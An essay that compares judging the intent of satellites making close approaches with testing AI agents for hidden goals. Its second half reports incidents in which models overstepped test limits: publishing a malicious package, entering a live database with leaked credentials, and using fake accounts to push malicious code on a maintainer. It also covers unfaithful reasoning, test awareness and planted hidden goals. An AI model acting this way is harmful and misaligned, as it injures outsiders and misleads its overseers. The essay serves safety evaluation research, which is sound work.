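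Satellites that approach others in the geostationary ring move at a similar pace. In October 2017, Luch drifted towards the French and Italian satellite Athena-Fidus at about 0.9 degrees a day, or roughly 28 kilometres an hour. At that speed, it would have crossed a 50-kilometre zone in under two hours. Luch started more than five degrees away, so trackers could see it coming for almost six days, but they couldn't tell from its drift where it would stop. It stayed for over two months and came within 12.5 kilometres of Athena-Fidus.

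### What a defender could do in that time

A defender who relied on the public catalogue could easily miss the whole three and a half hours, because successive entries for Cosmos 2612 were typically eight hours apart. Governments and companies with better tracking could start by asking the operator of the visiting satellite what it was doing. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (Reitmann, 2026), a set of draft rules for UN delegations, proposes that satellite operators publish contact details for such a crisis and answer each other's messages promptly.

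Meanwhile, the defender could postpone sensitive transmissions, transfer urgent work to other satellites and arrange for someone to photograph the visiting satellite. It could also record its own satellite's condition in detail to make any later fault easier to explain. These precautions make sense whether the visitor is a weapon, is intercepting signals or has drifted off course.

Moving away is less attractive. If X36 changed its speed by one metre per second, it would be about 17 kilometres from its expected position after one orbit, but the visitor could follow by making a similar change. The RUSI essay on the Cosmos satellites points out that moving would also have altered the area X36 covered, which its operators had chosen to help Ukraine's forces. A visitor could therefore disrupt that coverage just by frightening the operators into moving X36.

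If the visitor closed in within ten minutes, a defender would have no time for most of this. A satellite in low orbit may not pass over one of its owner's ground stations in that time, so it would need a response programmed in advance. Programming it to dodge is fairly safe, but programming it to counterattack would be much more dangerous, because a harmless spacecraft with a stuck thruster could trigger the attack.

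### The agreement between the navies

Samson suggests that governments discuss agreed behaviour for military satellites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their navies before signing the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Their warships had been shadowing and harassing each other for years, with several collisions.

Under the agreement, either navy could still follow the other's ships without explaining why. A ship on surveillance had to stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision, and could not embarrass or endanger the ship it was watching. Crews were not to stage mock attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Each side would normally give three to five days' notice of actions on the high seas that would endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from the two navies met every year to go over what had gone wrong.

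The agreement set no minimum distance. That approach would also suit rules for satellites, because distance is a poor measure of danger in orbit. The agreement also limited harassment without requiring either side to give up spying. Historians generally credit it with making encounters safer, but it could not settle disagreements about where ships were allowed to go. In February 1988, for example, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

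The comparison is weaker for warning signs. A captain can see a gun aimed from another ship and radio the other captain to complain, but a jammer in orbit may look like any other antenna. The nearest equivalents to an aimed gun might be extending a robotic arm during an uninvited visit, or releasing a smaller object nearby, as Cosmos 2543 did in 2020. The navies also had a strong reason to cooperate, because both had crews who could drown in a collision. The United States, Russia and China would still each gain something from limits on how the others behave, because each has satellites that the others approach.

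### What Article IX requires

Space law already contains a rule of conduct that could apply to close approaches. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act in space with "due regard" to the corresponding interests of other parties to the treaty. A state that has reason to believe its planned activity would cause potentially harmful interference with other parties' activities must consult them before going ahead. A state that expects such interference from another's activity may request a consultation.

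The duty is weak because the state planning the visit is the first to judge whether it applies. The treaty doesn't define due regard, and Samson notes that each actor interprets it for itself. The treaty also doesn't oblige a state to cancel its plans after consulting. Johnson and colleagues found no case up to 2022 of a country claiming that a close approach to its satellite broke international law, including Article IX. Governments that make uninvited visits themselves may be reluctant to set that precedent.

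Another provision, Article XI, might be easier to use. It asks states to report the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities as far as is feasible and practicable. In its July 2026 statement to the UN working group on space, Secure World Foundation suggested that states use it to announce close approaches. The UN would then send the information to every government, whereas a notice like Japan's declaration about ADRAS-J reaches only those who look for it on a national website. But Russia has decided to stop reporting its military satellites to the UN, so it is less likely to announce their manoeuvres this way.

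### The talks in Geneva

The United States and its allies have mainly favoured voluntary norms, while Russia and China have pushed for a treaty. In 2023 a UN committee voted to give each approach its own working group. Delegations warned that parallel talks would deepen the split, Breaking Defense reported. The UN later replaced this plan with a single working group on preventing an arms race in space, which meets in Geneva for two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

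*Open in Name Only* (West, 2025) describes the group's first session, in which Russia and China opposed going ahead without an agreed agenda, while Germany and others wanted to begin. In July 2025 the delegations agreed to work on two tracks, one for possible legal obligations and one for voluntary measures. Samson and West (2025) called this cautious progress but complained of silence on key threats.

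Rendezvous and proximity operations (RPOs) were on the agenda for the third session, in July 2026. On 9 July, Britain hosted an event on them, which the UN listed as *Rendez-vous and Proximity Operations* (2026). Russia hosted *No First Placement of Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) at the same time.

Russia still wants limits on weapons, but its October proposal, as reported by RIA Novosti, would not settle how close an unarmed satellite may come to another. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats*, Russia and China accepted in an earlier UN group that the law of armed conflict applies in space but disputed that the group should discuss it. The same recap reports that delegations were increasingly interested in rules on notice and consultation before approaching foreign satellites.

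US Space Command has published rules of responsible behaviour for its own operations, and Reitmann drew on them for his draft. When American officials called the Cosmos 2612 approach "deliberately reckless", they were complaining about conduct, which fits their preference for norms. However, American GSSAP satellites have also made many uncoordinated approaches, which weakens their position.

*Unlocking Progress on PAROS* (2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), reports that most states support a mixture of binding and voluntary measures. In July, Pakistan proposed text for both, including language on uncoordinated RPOs. The Philippines reaffirmed its support for due regard, self-restraint and the protection of civilian services, according to its space agency, PhilSA (2026).

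Canada explored a treaty banning missile tests that destroy satellites. VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026), an account of the event where Canada and Pakistan presented their papers, explains the reasoning. Other countries can see such tests, so a ban would be feasible to verify. Governments banned most nuclear tests in 1963, after mistrust and verification problems had blocked a complete ban. They could likewise start here with what they can verify. They also would not have to judge the motive for a test, because the debris from a destroyed satellite is harmful whatever the purpose. Close approaches to satellites are much harder to regulate because the same manoeuvre could be an attack or a repair.

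The group achieved little in its second year, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense report. West said the opposing governments appeared to be living in two different worlds. The group will discuss RPOs again at the end of 2027 and is due to make its recommendations in mid-2028.

### Which visits would the drafts forbid?

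Proposals that sound alike would have very different consequences. Reitmann's draft requires the owner's agreement only for visits that involve physical contact, such as docking or capture. It also asks for public notice before RPOs that are part of military tests or exercises, and before the release of smaller satellites. Russia would therefore have had to announce the objects released by Cosmos 2542 and 2543. An intelligence visit without contact would remain lawful if it was safe and showed due regard. Russia could therefore defend the approach to X36 under this draft, but it would have to argue that the approach was safe.

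Secure World Foundation would go further and have states promise to avoid all RPOs that are neither consensual nor coordinated. The approach to X36 would almost certainly break that promise, as would many visits by Luch and the American GSSAP satellites. This is the clearer rule, but also the one the three countries with the most to give up are least likely to accept.

There can be good reasons to inspect a foreign satellite uninvited. An inspection might reveal whether an unexplained spacecraft carries a weapon or whether a state is complying with a future treaty, and advance notice would give the other side time to hide things. One compromise, modeled on the naval agreement, is to permit inspections but regulate how they are done. The rules could require an inspecting satellite to pass by instead of staying, follow a path that remains safe if its engine fails, and release nothing. Satellites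 that take photographs could still do so under these rules, but eavesdroppers such as Luch and PAN need to stay nearby, so the governments that operate them would probably resist.

### Territory and bodyguards

Keep-out zones raise a legal problem. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states from appropriating any part of space, and a permanent keep-out zone looks very much like a claim to own the space inside it. As Johnson and colleagues read the treaty, a state may not physically interfere with another state's satellite, but it also may not stop others from approaching its own.

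The problem mostly disappears if states agree to stay out of each other's zones, since each would only be limiting its own conduct. A state acting alone could declare a zone and ask visitors to identify themselves, as several countries do for aircraft over international waters without claiming the airspace. A threat to shoot at anything that entered would be much harder to justify, because entry alone would not show the reasonable probability of harm that the law requires on Azcárate Ortega's reading.

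Zones could also inconvenience honest operators. If 500 satellites in the geostationary ring each had a zone with a radius of 50 kilometres, the zones could cover almost a fifth of the ring. A satellite moving to a new slot at 0.9 degrees a day travels about 70 kilometres below the ring on average, so it would often pass underneath the zones. One that saves fuel by moving at 0.5 degrees a day is only about 39 kilometres below the ring and would pass through them. It makes more sense to reserve zones for a few satellites whose loss could start a war, such as those that warn of missile launches. Samson likewise suggests that attention to rendezvous and proximity operations might focus on militarily sensitive satellites in the ring.

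Guardians are harder to justify than zones because they could also attack. Johnson and colleagues warn that a rival might take one for a weapon being moved into position, particularly if its owner had launched it in secret. The owner could reduce suspicion by announcing the guardian, keeping it beside the satellite it protects and equipping it only with cameras. Those cameras could also provide evidence in disputes. Pictures from close by could have shown whether Cosmos 2612 came within 26 metres of X36 or only within 500 metres. However, foreign governments would still have to believe that the guardian carried only cameras, and even an unarmed one could ram another spacecraft.

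### Obedience until the order comes

A hostile operator can obey every rule until its government orders an attack. A weapon could wait for years 51 kilometres from its target, just outside a restricted zone, and then might cross the zone in ten minutes. No rule about approaches can prevent this, but a good one can make entering the zone much stronger evidence of hostile intent than the same manoeuvre is today.

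Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a satellite is hostile. Without a rule, honest inspection satellites and weapons might come within 50 kilometres of another satellite equally often, so the observer would learn nothing from an approach. Now suppose a rule requires permission to come that close, and 1 per cent of honest satellites and half of hostile ones break it. A violation would raise the observer's estimate from 10 per cent to about 85, while compliance would lower it only to about 5. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic that a violation would shift the estimate much more than compliance, because a patient attacker loses very little by obeying the rule.

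The benefit depends almost entirely on how consistently honest operators follow the rule. If 20 per cent of them ignored it, an entry would raise the estimate only to about 22 per cent. Governments that want to recognise hostile visits therefore have a reason to stop making uninvited visits themselves, even if their rivals continue.

A breach also gives governments grounds to act while the purpose is still in dispute. They can protest, demand consultations or refuse to do business with the operator. Porras proposed that a coalition of states buy space technology and services only from countries and companies that follow transparency measures such as advance notice of manoeuvres. This would not need Russian or American agreement, but it would not directly affect Russia's military satellites, which have no foreign customers.

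Armed force, however, would still require a judgement of intent. To disable a satellite before it did any harm, a government would have to show that an attack was likely, and the satellite might have entered the zone because its thruster had failed. The commander would have better evidence than before and perhaps ten minutes to consider it.

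## How are AI agents checked for goals other than the stated ones?

Researchers can restart an AI agent in the middle of a task, change one fact and see what it does next. Nobody outside Russia can run a similar test on Cosmos 2612 by making it repeat its approach under different orders. Researchers can also read the notes an agent writes while it works and measure its internal activity. They need this extra evidence because training can leave an agent with a goal that nobody chose, and the same good behaviour can come from different goals.

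Most tests of AI models measure capability, for example whether a model can break into a computer network. A test of an agent's goals has to measure propensity, which is how often the agent does a harmful thing that it is able to do. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such tests as "still nascent". The four main methods are testing behaviour in simulated settings, reading a model's written reasoning, examining its internals, and practising on models in which colleagues have planted a goal. In 2026 researchers had to apply the first three to actual incidents, in which models from several companies had attacked real computers during security tests.

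### A hundred invented exercises

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to find out what people could misuse them for. The testers had therefore left the internet connected and switched off the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

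UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. AISI says the attempt did no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises to find out how common such behaviour is.

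1. *Set-up.* Software writes a detailed scenario, with a target that the model is allowed to attack and a summary of earlier attempts that failed.
2. *Simulation.* A second AI model plays the part of the computers and the internet. Whenever the tested model issues a command, the second model invents a realistic reply, so nothing reaches a real machine.
3. *Grading.* Another AI model records how far the tested model went, from looking into an outsider's project to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

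| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The July attack was clearly not an isolated event, and other developers' models also behave this way. The low scores are harder to interpret. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so its score of zero may partly reflect a lack of capability. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly cited the limits of the task, as its developer would want, but also showed more awareness that the exercise might be a test of its conduct. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have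 gone further with more memory.

The rates also depend heavily on the exercise. Anthropic built its own version, deliberately placing the only solution outside the permitted scope, for *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026). Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, although AISI had measured 1 per cent or less for both.

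### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a model does nothing harmful in n test runs. If its true rate of harmful acts is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model produces no harmful acts in 3,000 test runs, the upper limit on its rate of harmful acts is about 0.1 per cent. At any higher rate, more than 95 per cent of such test series would include at least one harmful act. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 1,000 harmful acts in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million runs without a harmful act.

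By the same formula, the upper limit on the rate of harmful acts is 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.5, after 500 clean runs, and 1 per cent for Opus 5.5, after 300. Both limits are probably too low, because the runs were not fully independent. AISI ran Opus 5.5 three times through each of the same 100 exercises. If the three attempts at an exercise always ended the same way, there were only 100 separate trials, and the limit is 3 per cent. If the grader detects only half of all harmful acts, each limit doubles.

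The formula applies only to uses that resemble the tests. Few customers ask a model to hack into a network for hours on end, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour unlikely in ordinary work. But a clean record on familiar tasks doesn't show how a model will behave on a kind of task that nobody has tested. Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, which is the combination its models encountered on the real internet.

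### When a model recognises the test

A test also stops resembling use if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Take the worst case, in which a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, recognises a share a of the tests, and never thinks it is under test in real use. Only the other runs then carry any information, and the limit rises to about

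p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − a)).

If a model recognised 90 per cent of 300 tests as tests, to use an invented figure, only the other 30 would count as evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested. Even if it did nothing harmful in those 30, its rate of harmful behaviour in such cases could still be nearly 10 per cent. If it recognised all 300, the results would put no upper limit on that rate.

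AISI measured models' awareness of being tested in two ways. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test, meaning a test of whether it respects its limits, in only 2 per cent of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified such a test in 45 per cent of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but searching only the reasoning for suspicion could badly underestimate how often a model can recognise a test. Anthropic's later models showed much more awareness than Mythos 5 and attacked much less.

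XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models behaved better. AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment because awareness rose at the same time. Anthropic has some evidence that its training helped. In its September assessment, adding more alignment exercises to training reduced one of the faults behind the attacks, a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way favoured carrying on. Better alignment and greater awareness could both have contributed to the drop from 60 per cent to 0.3 per cent between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

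Models can also suspect that their surroundings are fake without thinking that anyone is testing their conduct. This suspicion may have the opposite effect on the results, because a model might attack more freely if it believes the victims are not real. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 per cent for the rest. AISI therefore left Astra out of its main analysis of the July attack.

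Järviniemi and colleagues advise, with good reason, against discarding every harmful run in which a model writes that nothing is real. Mythos 5 wrote the same thing in July about a real person. They also cite OpenAI's finding that a model expressed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real. At that rate, it would happen in 7,600 of every million real uses.

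### Reading the reasoning

Current models usually write a chain of thought before they act, which is text that works through the task. Investigators read it to find the reasons for an action. Anthropic trusts reading the chain of thought and questioning the model directly more than any other method, because researchers have the most experience with these two. But a model does not always write down everything that affects its behaviour, and in the summer of 2026 a company drew a wrong conclusion from the chain of thought of a model it had trained.

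On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models, which include Mythos and Opus, broke into the systems of real organisations. An outside company had built the exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic first said the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. By September it had found a fourth incident and changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

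The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5, the same model as in AISI's test. To solve its exercise, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of the machines leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database. Throughout, the model's reasoning described the internet as simulated.

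To test that description, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, without the task history. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly called the evidence real only three times, or about 1 per cent. Part of this gap comes from the method, since the copies had to answer a question that the model could ignore during the original run. But it ignored the question in only 27 per cent of cases. In another 72 per cent, it judged the evidence to be part of the simulation. The model could therefore evidently recognise real evidence, but mostly misjudged it during the task.

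AISI found the same bias in its own case when it asked models whether the maintainer was real, and it listed 15 kinds of bad argument. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 per cent, it pointed out that the clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. AISI saw no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real, whereas random mistakes should have favoured each conclusion some of the time.

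Asking an agent directly can also be unreliable, because its answers may change with when it is asked and who it expects to read them. Anthropic asked Mythos 5, at many points in the record of the PyPI run, whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had settled on its plan, up to 88 per cent of the answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although there was more evidence by then that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent when the question promised that no operator would read the reply.

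More generally, a model's account of its own actions can mislead the people and software that oversee it.

### Changing the facts and running it again

Investigators can check an AI agent's goals without relying on its own account by editing the record of a run, restarting the model from the edited point, and counting how often it takes each action. If the agent attacked because of a false belief, correcting that belief in the record should stop the attack.

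Anthropic added signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside its exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. The model gave up its original route only when the record included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of runs.

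AISI edited the summary that Mythos 5 received of its own earlier work. Such summaries are routine in long tasks because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. AISI added up to 16 statements and hints that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it resumed the task with all 16, it still continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. The formula for clean records, applied in reverse, implies a true rate of at least 89 per cent. When Mythos 5 was also explicitly told not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

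Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three of these models, all from Anthropic.

The two investigations seem to disagree about whether a plain statement of the facts stops Mythos 5, perhaps because they put the statement in different places. Anthropic put its decisive line immediately before the model's next action, whereas AISI's corrections were in a long summary at the start of 50 turns of work. In a separate experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, and in 40 per cent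 when three turns of its own activity followed. An instruction at the start of a task may therefore have lost its effect hours later.

Most reruns begin after the model has already started on a harmful course, so the measured rates partly reflect its tendency to continue. The model may also detect something odd in the replies from the simulated internet. Comparisons between edited and unedited runs are more reliable than any single rate because both kinds of run share these problems.

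### Looking inside the model

A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces the next word. Activations can carry information that never appears in the output. Anthropic used two tools to read them. A natural language autoencoder converts activations into a descriptive paragraph, and the template lens measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word.

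The results hint that Mythos 5's reasoning expressed more certainty than its internal activity did. Where the reasoning described the environment as simulated, the template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text. In 44 of the 234 actions whose reasoning mentioned a simulation, the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real.

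Anthropic rightly calls this evidence weak. The autoencoder can invent things, and the count of 44 out of 234 would be more informative if compared with how often it reports "real" when a model is working in a true simulation. Some of its descriptions are also ambiguous. In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, it repeatedly described the model as rationalising, using phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". These descriptions may expose a hidden motive, or they may be a fair summary of the text, because the model was then writing out reasons to continue.

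Both tools detect concepts that are active at a given moment, not goals themselves. An investigator still has to infer from those concepts what the agent would do in other situations.

### Searching for a planted goal

Nobody knows for certain what Mythos 5 was aiming at, so the incidents can't be used to measure how accurate the methods are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret goal and asked other researchers to find it, so that the findings could be compared with a known answer.

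The model's goal was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training, whether or not this helped the user. The team first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 quirks of these scorers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit most of the quirks and to hide the goal when asked about it. The model also exploited quirks that were not part of this second stage. It had therefore learned something more general than a list of habits, which justifies calling it a goal.

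Four teams who knew nothing about this then investigated the model. Three found the goal by combining searches of the training data, probing conversations with the model, and a tool that splits activations into recognisable concepts. The fourth team failed to find it and could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would.

Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the results suggest that access matters. An outside auditor with a customer's access is in the same position as the team that failed. The winning teams also had an advantage over real auditors because the training data contained documents about the scorers' quirks, whereas a goal that emerged by accident might leave no such evidence. And the game included no model without a hidden goal, so it could not show how often auditors find one where there is none.

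Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) widened the exercise in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours. The 14 behaviours include flattery and secret political loyalties, and the models do not disclose them when asked directly. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well by themselves gave the agent little help. Planted behaviours were also easier to detect in models that had learned them from documents than in models that had learned them from demonstrations. A success rate for one kind of planted behaviour may therefore not carry over to another, let alone to a goal that nobody planted.

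A clean audit is more reassuring when auditors have a higher success rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden goal and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find three-quarters of such goals, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 3 per cent. If they find only a quarter of the goals that arise naturally, it lowers the chance to about 8 per cent, which is hardly better than no audit.

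### Malice, recklessness or misunderstanding?

Misunderstanding, recklessness and malice usually describe people, but they can also describe patterns of behaviour. An agent acts from misunderstanding if it has a false premise about what is real or permitted, and stops once someone corrects it. It is reckless if it continues with its task although harm is likely. It would be malicious if it tended to seek harm even when its task did not call for any. The reruns by Anthropic and AISI come close to testing these distinctions, although neither organisation uses this three-way scheme.

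| Incident | False premise | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacked a company, copied its users' data and deleted records | The company was a permitted target, because it shared a name with the fictional one | Attacks fell sharply after clues that nobody had authorised them |
| An unreleased Anthropic model broke into its target's neighbours on the network | The internet was a sealed replica | It always stopped when its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real |
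| Mythos 5 published a malicious package | The internet was simulated | Strong hints had no clear effect, but a flat statement stopped the original plan |
| Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer in AISI's test | The maintainer was an invented character | It continued in all 25 runs after 16 corrections |

Misunderstanding explains most in the case of Opus 4.7. The model recognised that the company was real but was mistaken about whether it had permission. It was still somewhat reckless, because it almost never checked an assumption that a single question could have settled.

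The evidence about the unreleased model is mixed. After its assigned target shut down, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. It later noticed a real company's name and stopped attacking, which looks like correcting an honest mistake. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. If every further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, half of the runs would still be going after about 120 actions. In another experiment, the instructions allowed the model to end a task without penalty if it had become impossible, and it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. An agent that sought to do damage would have had no reason to give up, so this is the best single piece of evidence against malice in any of the incidents. It also suggests a simple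 precaution for people who set such exercises, which is to let agents end impossible tasks without penalty.

Both investigations concluded that Mythos 5's conduct is best described as reckless. Its mistaken premise cannot explain that conduct, which hardly changed as the premise grew weaker. AISI suspects "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that would let it finish its task over what the evidence supports. AISI thinks training may have encouraged this habit by rewarding finished tasks, but it had no access to the training details. Anthropic, which had access, found no single cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on.

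Neither investigation found signs of malice. In its four incidents, Anthropic saw no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The fake accounts in AISI's test were a deliberate deception of a person, but they too served the exercise. These findings are evidence against a general wish to do harm. They are weaker evidence against a hidden goal that would appear only in rare circumstances, because an agent with such a goal could have behaved the same way.

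Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model in all settings is "very unlikely". It lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to the models' training and Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples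 left out of the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

In terms of the three categories, METR accepted that recklessness and misunderstanding were unlikely to lead to catastrophe for now, but not that anyone had excluded malice. Its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Under a separate agreement announced by Anthropic in September, METR is getting much wider access, including to staff and transcripts, to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for at least eight weeks. A low estimate of risk that depends mainly on what models cannot yet do will have to be justified again each time a more capable model appears.

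## Which lessons from satellites hold for AI agents?

Nearly fifty years of guessing at the purpose of foreign satellites suggest that a spacecraft's movements fit several goals, that its hardware doesn't reveal which of them its operator has, and that a hostile operator can easily declare good intentions. A government that wants assurance should therefore seek limits on what a spacecraft does and how far it can reach, instead of trying to certify its purpose.

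The satellite studies behind this argument hardly discuss AI agents, so applying the argument to agents is mostly inference. Each premise could fail for software that people can copy, restart and take apart.

### Conduct and copies

Ng and Russell's proof that many goals fit the same behaviour applies to all agents, including software. An agent that has repaired networks for a year without incident may be aiming at working networks, or at whatever earns approval. But the proof assumes a fixed setting, and a developer can change an AI agent's setting at will. AISI could largely distinguish recklessness from misunderstanding in Mythos 5 by restarting it with 16 corrections to its beliefs. Telescope observations of Cosmos 2612 could not have shown which of the two explained its controllers' actions.

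Reruns can rule out many goals, but not those that would affect a model's behaviour only in circumstances the testers failed to imagine or couldn't imitate convincingly, since the model may recognise a test. The first premise still holds for AI agents, though in a weaker form.

Running many copies of one AI model makes testing easier, because a test of one copy is informative about all of them, but it also concentrates the risk. Suppose that 1,000 satellites have unrelated operators, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile. The expected number of hostile satellites is one, and the chance of more than five is below 0.1 per cent. Suppose instead that a company runs 1,000 copies of one model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that training gave the model a harmful goal. The expected number of copies with the goal is still one, but either all 1,000 have it or none do.

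### Weights and permissions

An AI agent's closest equivalent to a satellite's hardware is its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, together with the tools and access it gets when deployed, such as passwords, software and a network connection. The chips that run the agent don't indicate its goals.

An inspector with a copy of a model's weights can examine every number in them, which is far more than a camera in orbit could learn about a foreign spacecraft. But researchers still can't reliably read a goal from those numbers, so the second premise holds for AI agents for now. It holds for satellites because their purpose is in their operators' orders, which a better camera wouldn't reveal. If a model has a learned goal, however, the weights must somehow encode it, so better tools for reading them could one day overturn the premise for AI agents.

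The agent's equipment is easier to check. An agent with no network connection can't attack a stranger's computer, just as RemoveDEBRIS, with no engine, couldn't reach a foreign satellite. But someone can change an agent's permissions in seconds, perhaps by mistake, while nobody could have accidentally fitted an engine to RemoveDEBRIS after launch. In the Claude exercises, the assurance that there was no internet access was false, which shows why a certifier would have to test such a limit and not just read a description of it.

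### Two kinds of declaration

A satellite operator at least knows what it plans to do, but an AI developer can sincerely declare that its agent pursues only the stated goals and be wrong. Punishing false declarations would make developers more honest and perhaps more careful, but they could still lack the knowledge to declare an agent's goals accurately.

The agent's own declaration is even weaker evidence of its intent. A model that admitted to a hidden goal might lose that goal through retraining, so it would have a reason to give the same answer as a harmless model. Mythos 5's answers about possible harm also varied with who it expected to read them.

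A developer can send a signal that is harder to fake by letting outsiders investigate and publish what they find, as Anthropic has agreed to do with METR. A company that knew of a serious fault would have more to lose from this than one that didn't. This helps outsiders tell honest companies from dishonest ones, but an honest company may still have a dangerous model.

### What a limit is worth

All three premises hold well enough to make limits attractive. Let p be the chance that an agent attempts a forbidden act during a task, and b the chance that a barrier fails to stop the attempt. The chance of a forbidden act succeeding is then

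pb ≤ b.

The inequality holds even if p is 1, so a certifier who knows b doesn't need to judge the agent's goals. If 3,000 independent attempts to get through the barrier all fail, b is probably below about 0.1 per cent.

This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, an agent may be able to try again. If b is 0.1 per cent for each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63 per cent. Second, attempts aren't random draws. A barrier might stop 3,000 familiar attacks and fail every time against one the testers didn't know, so the testers need to be at least as skilled as the agent.

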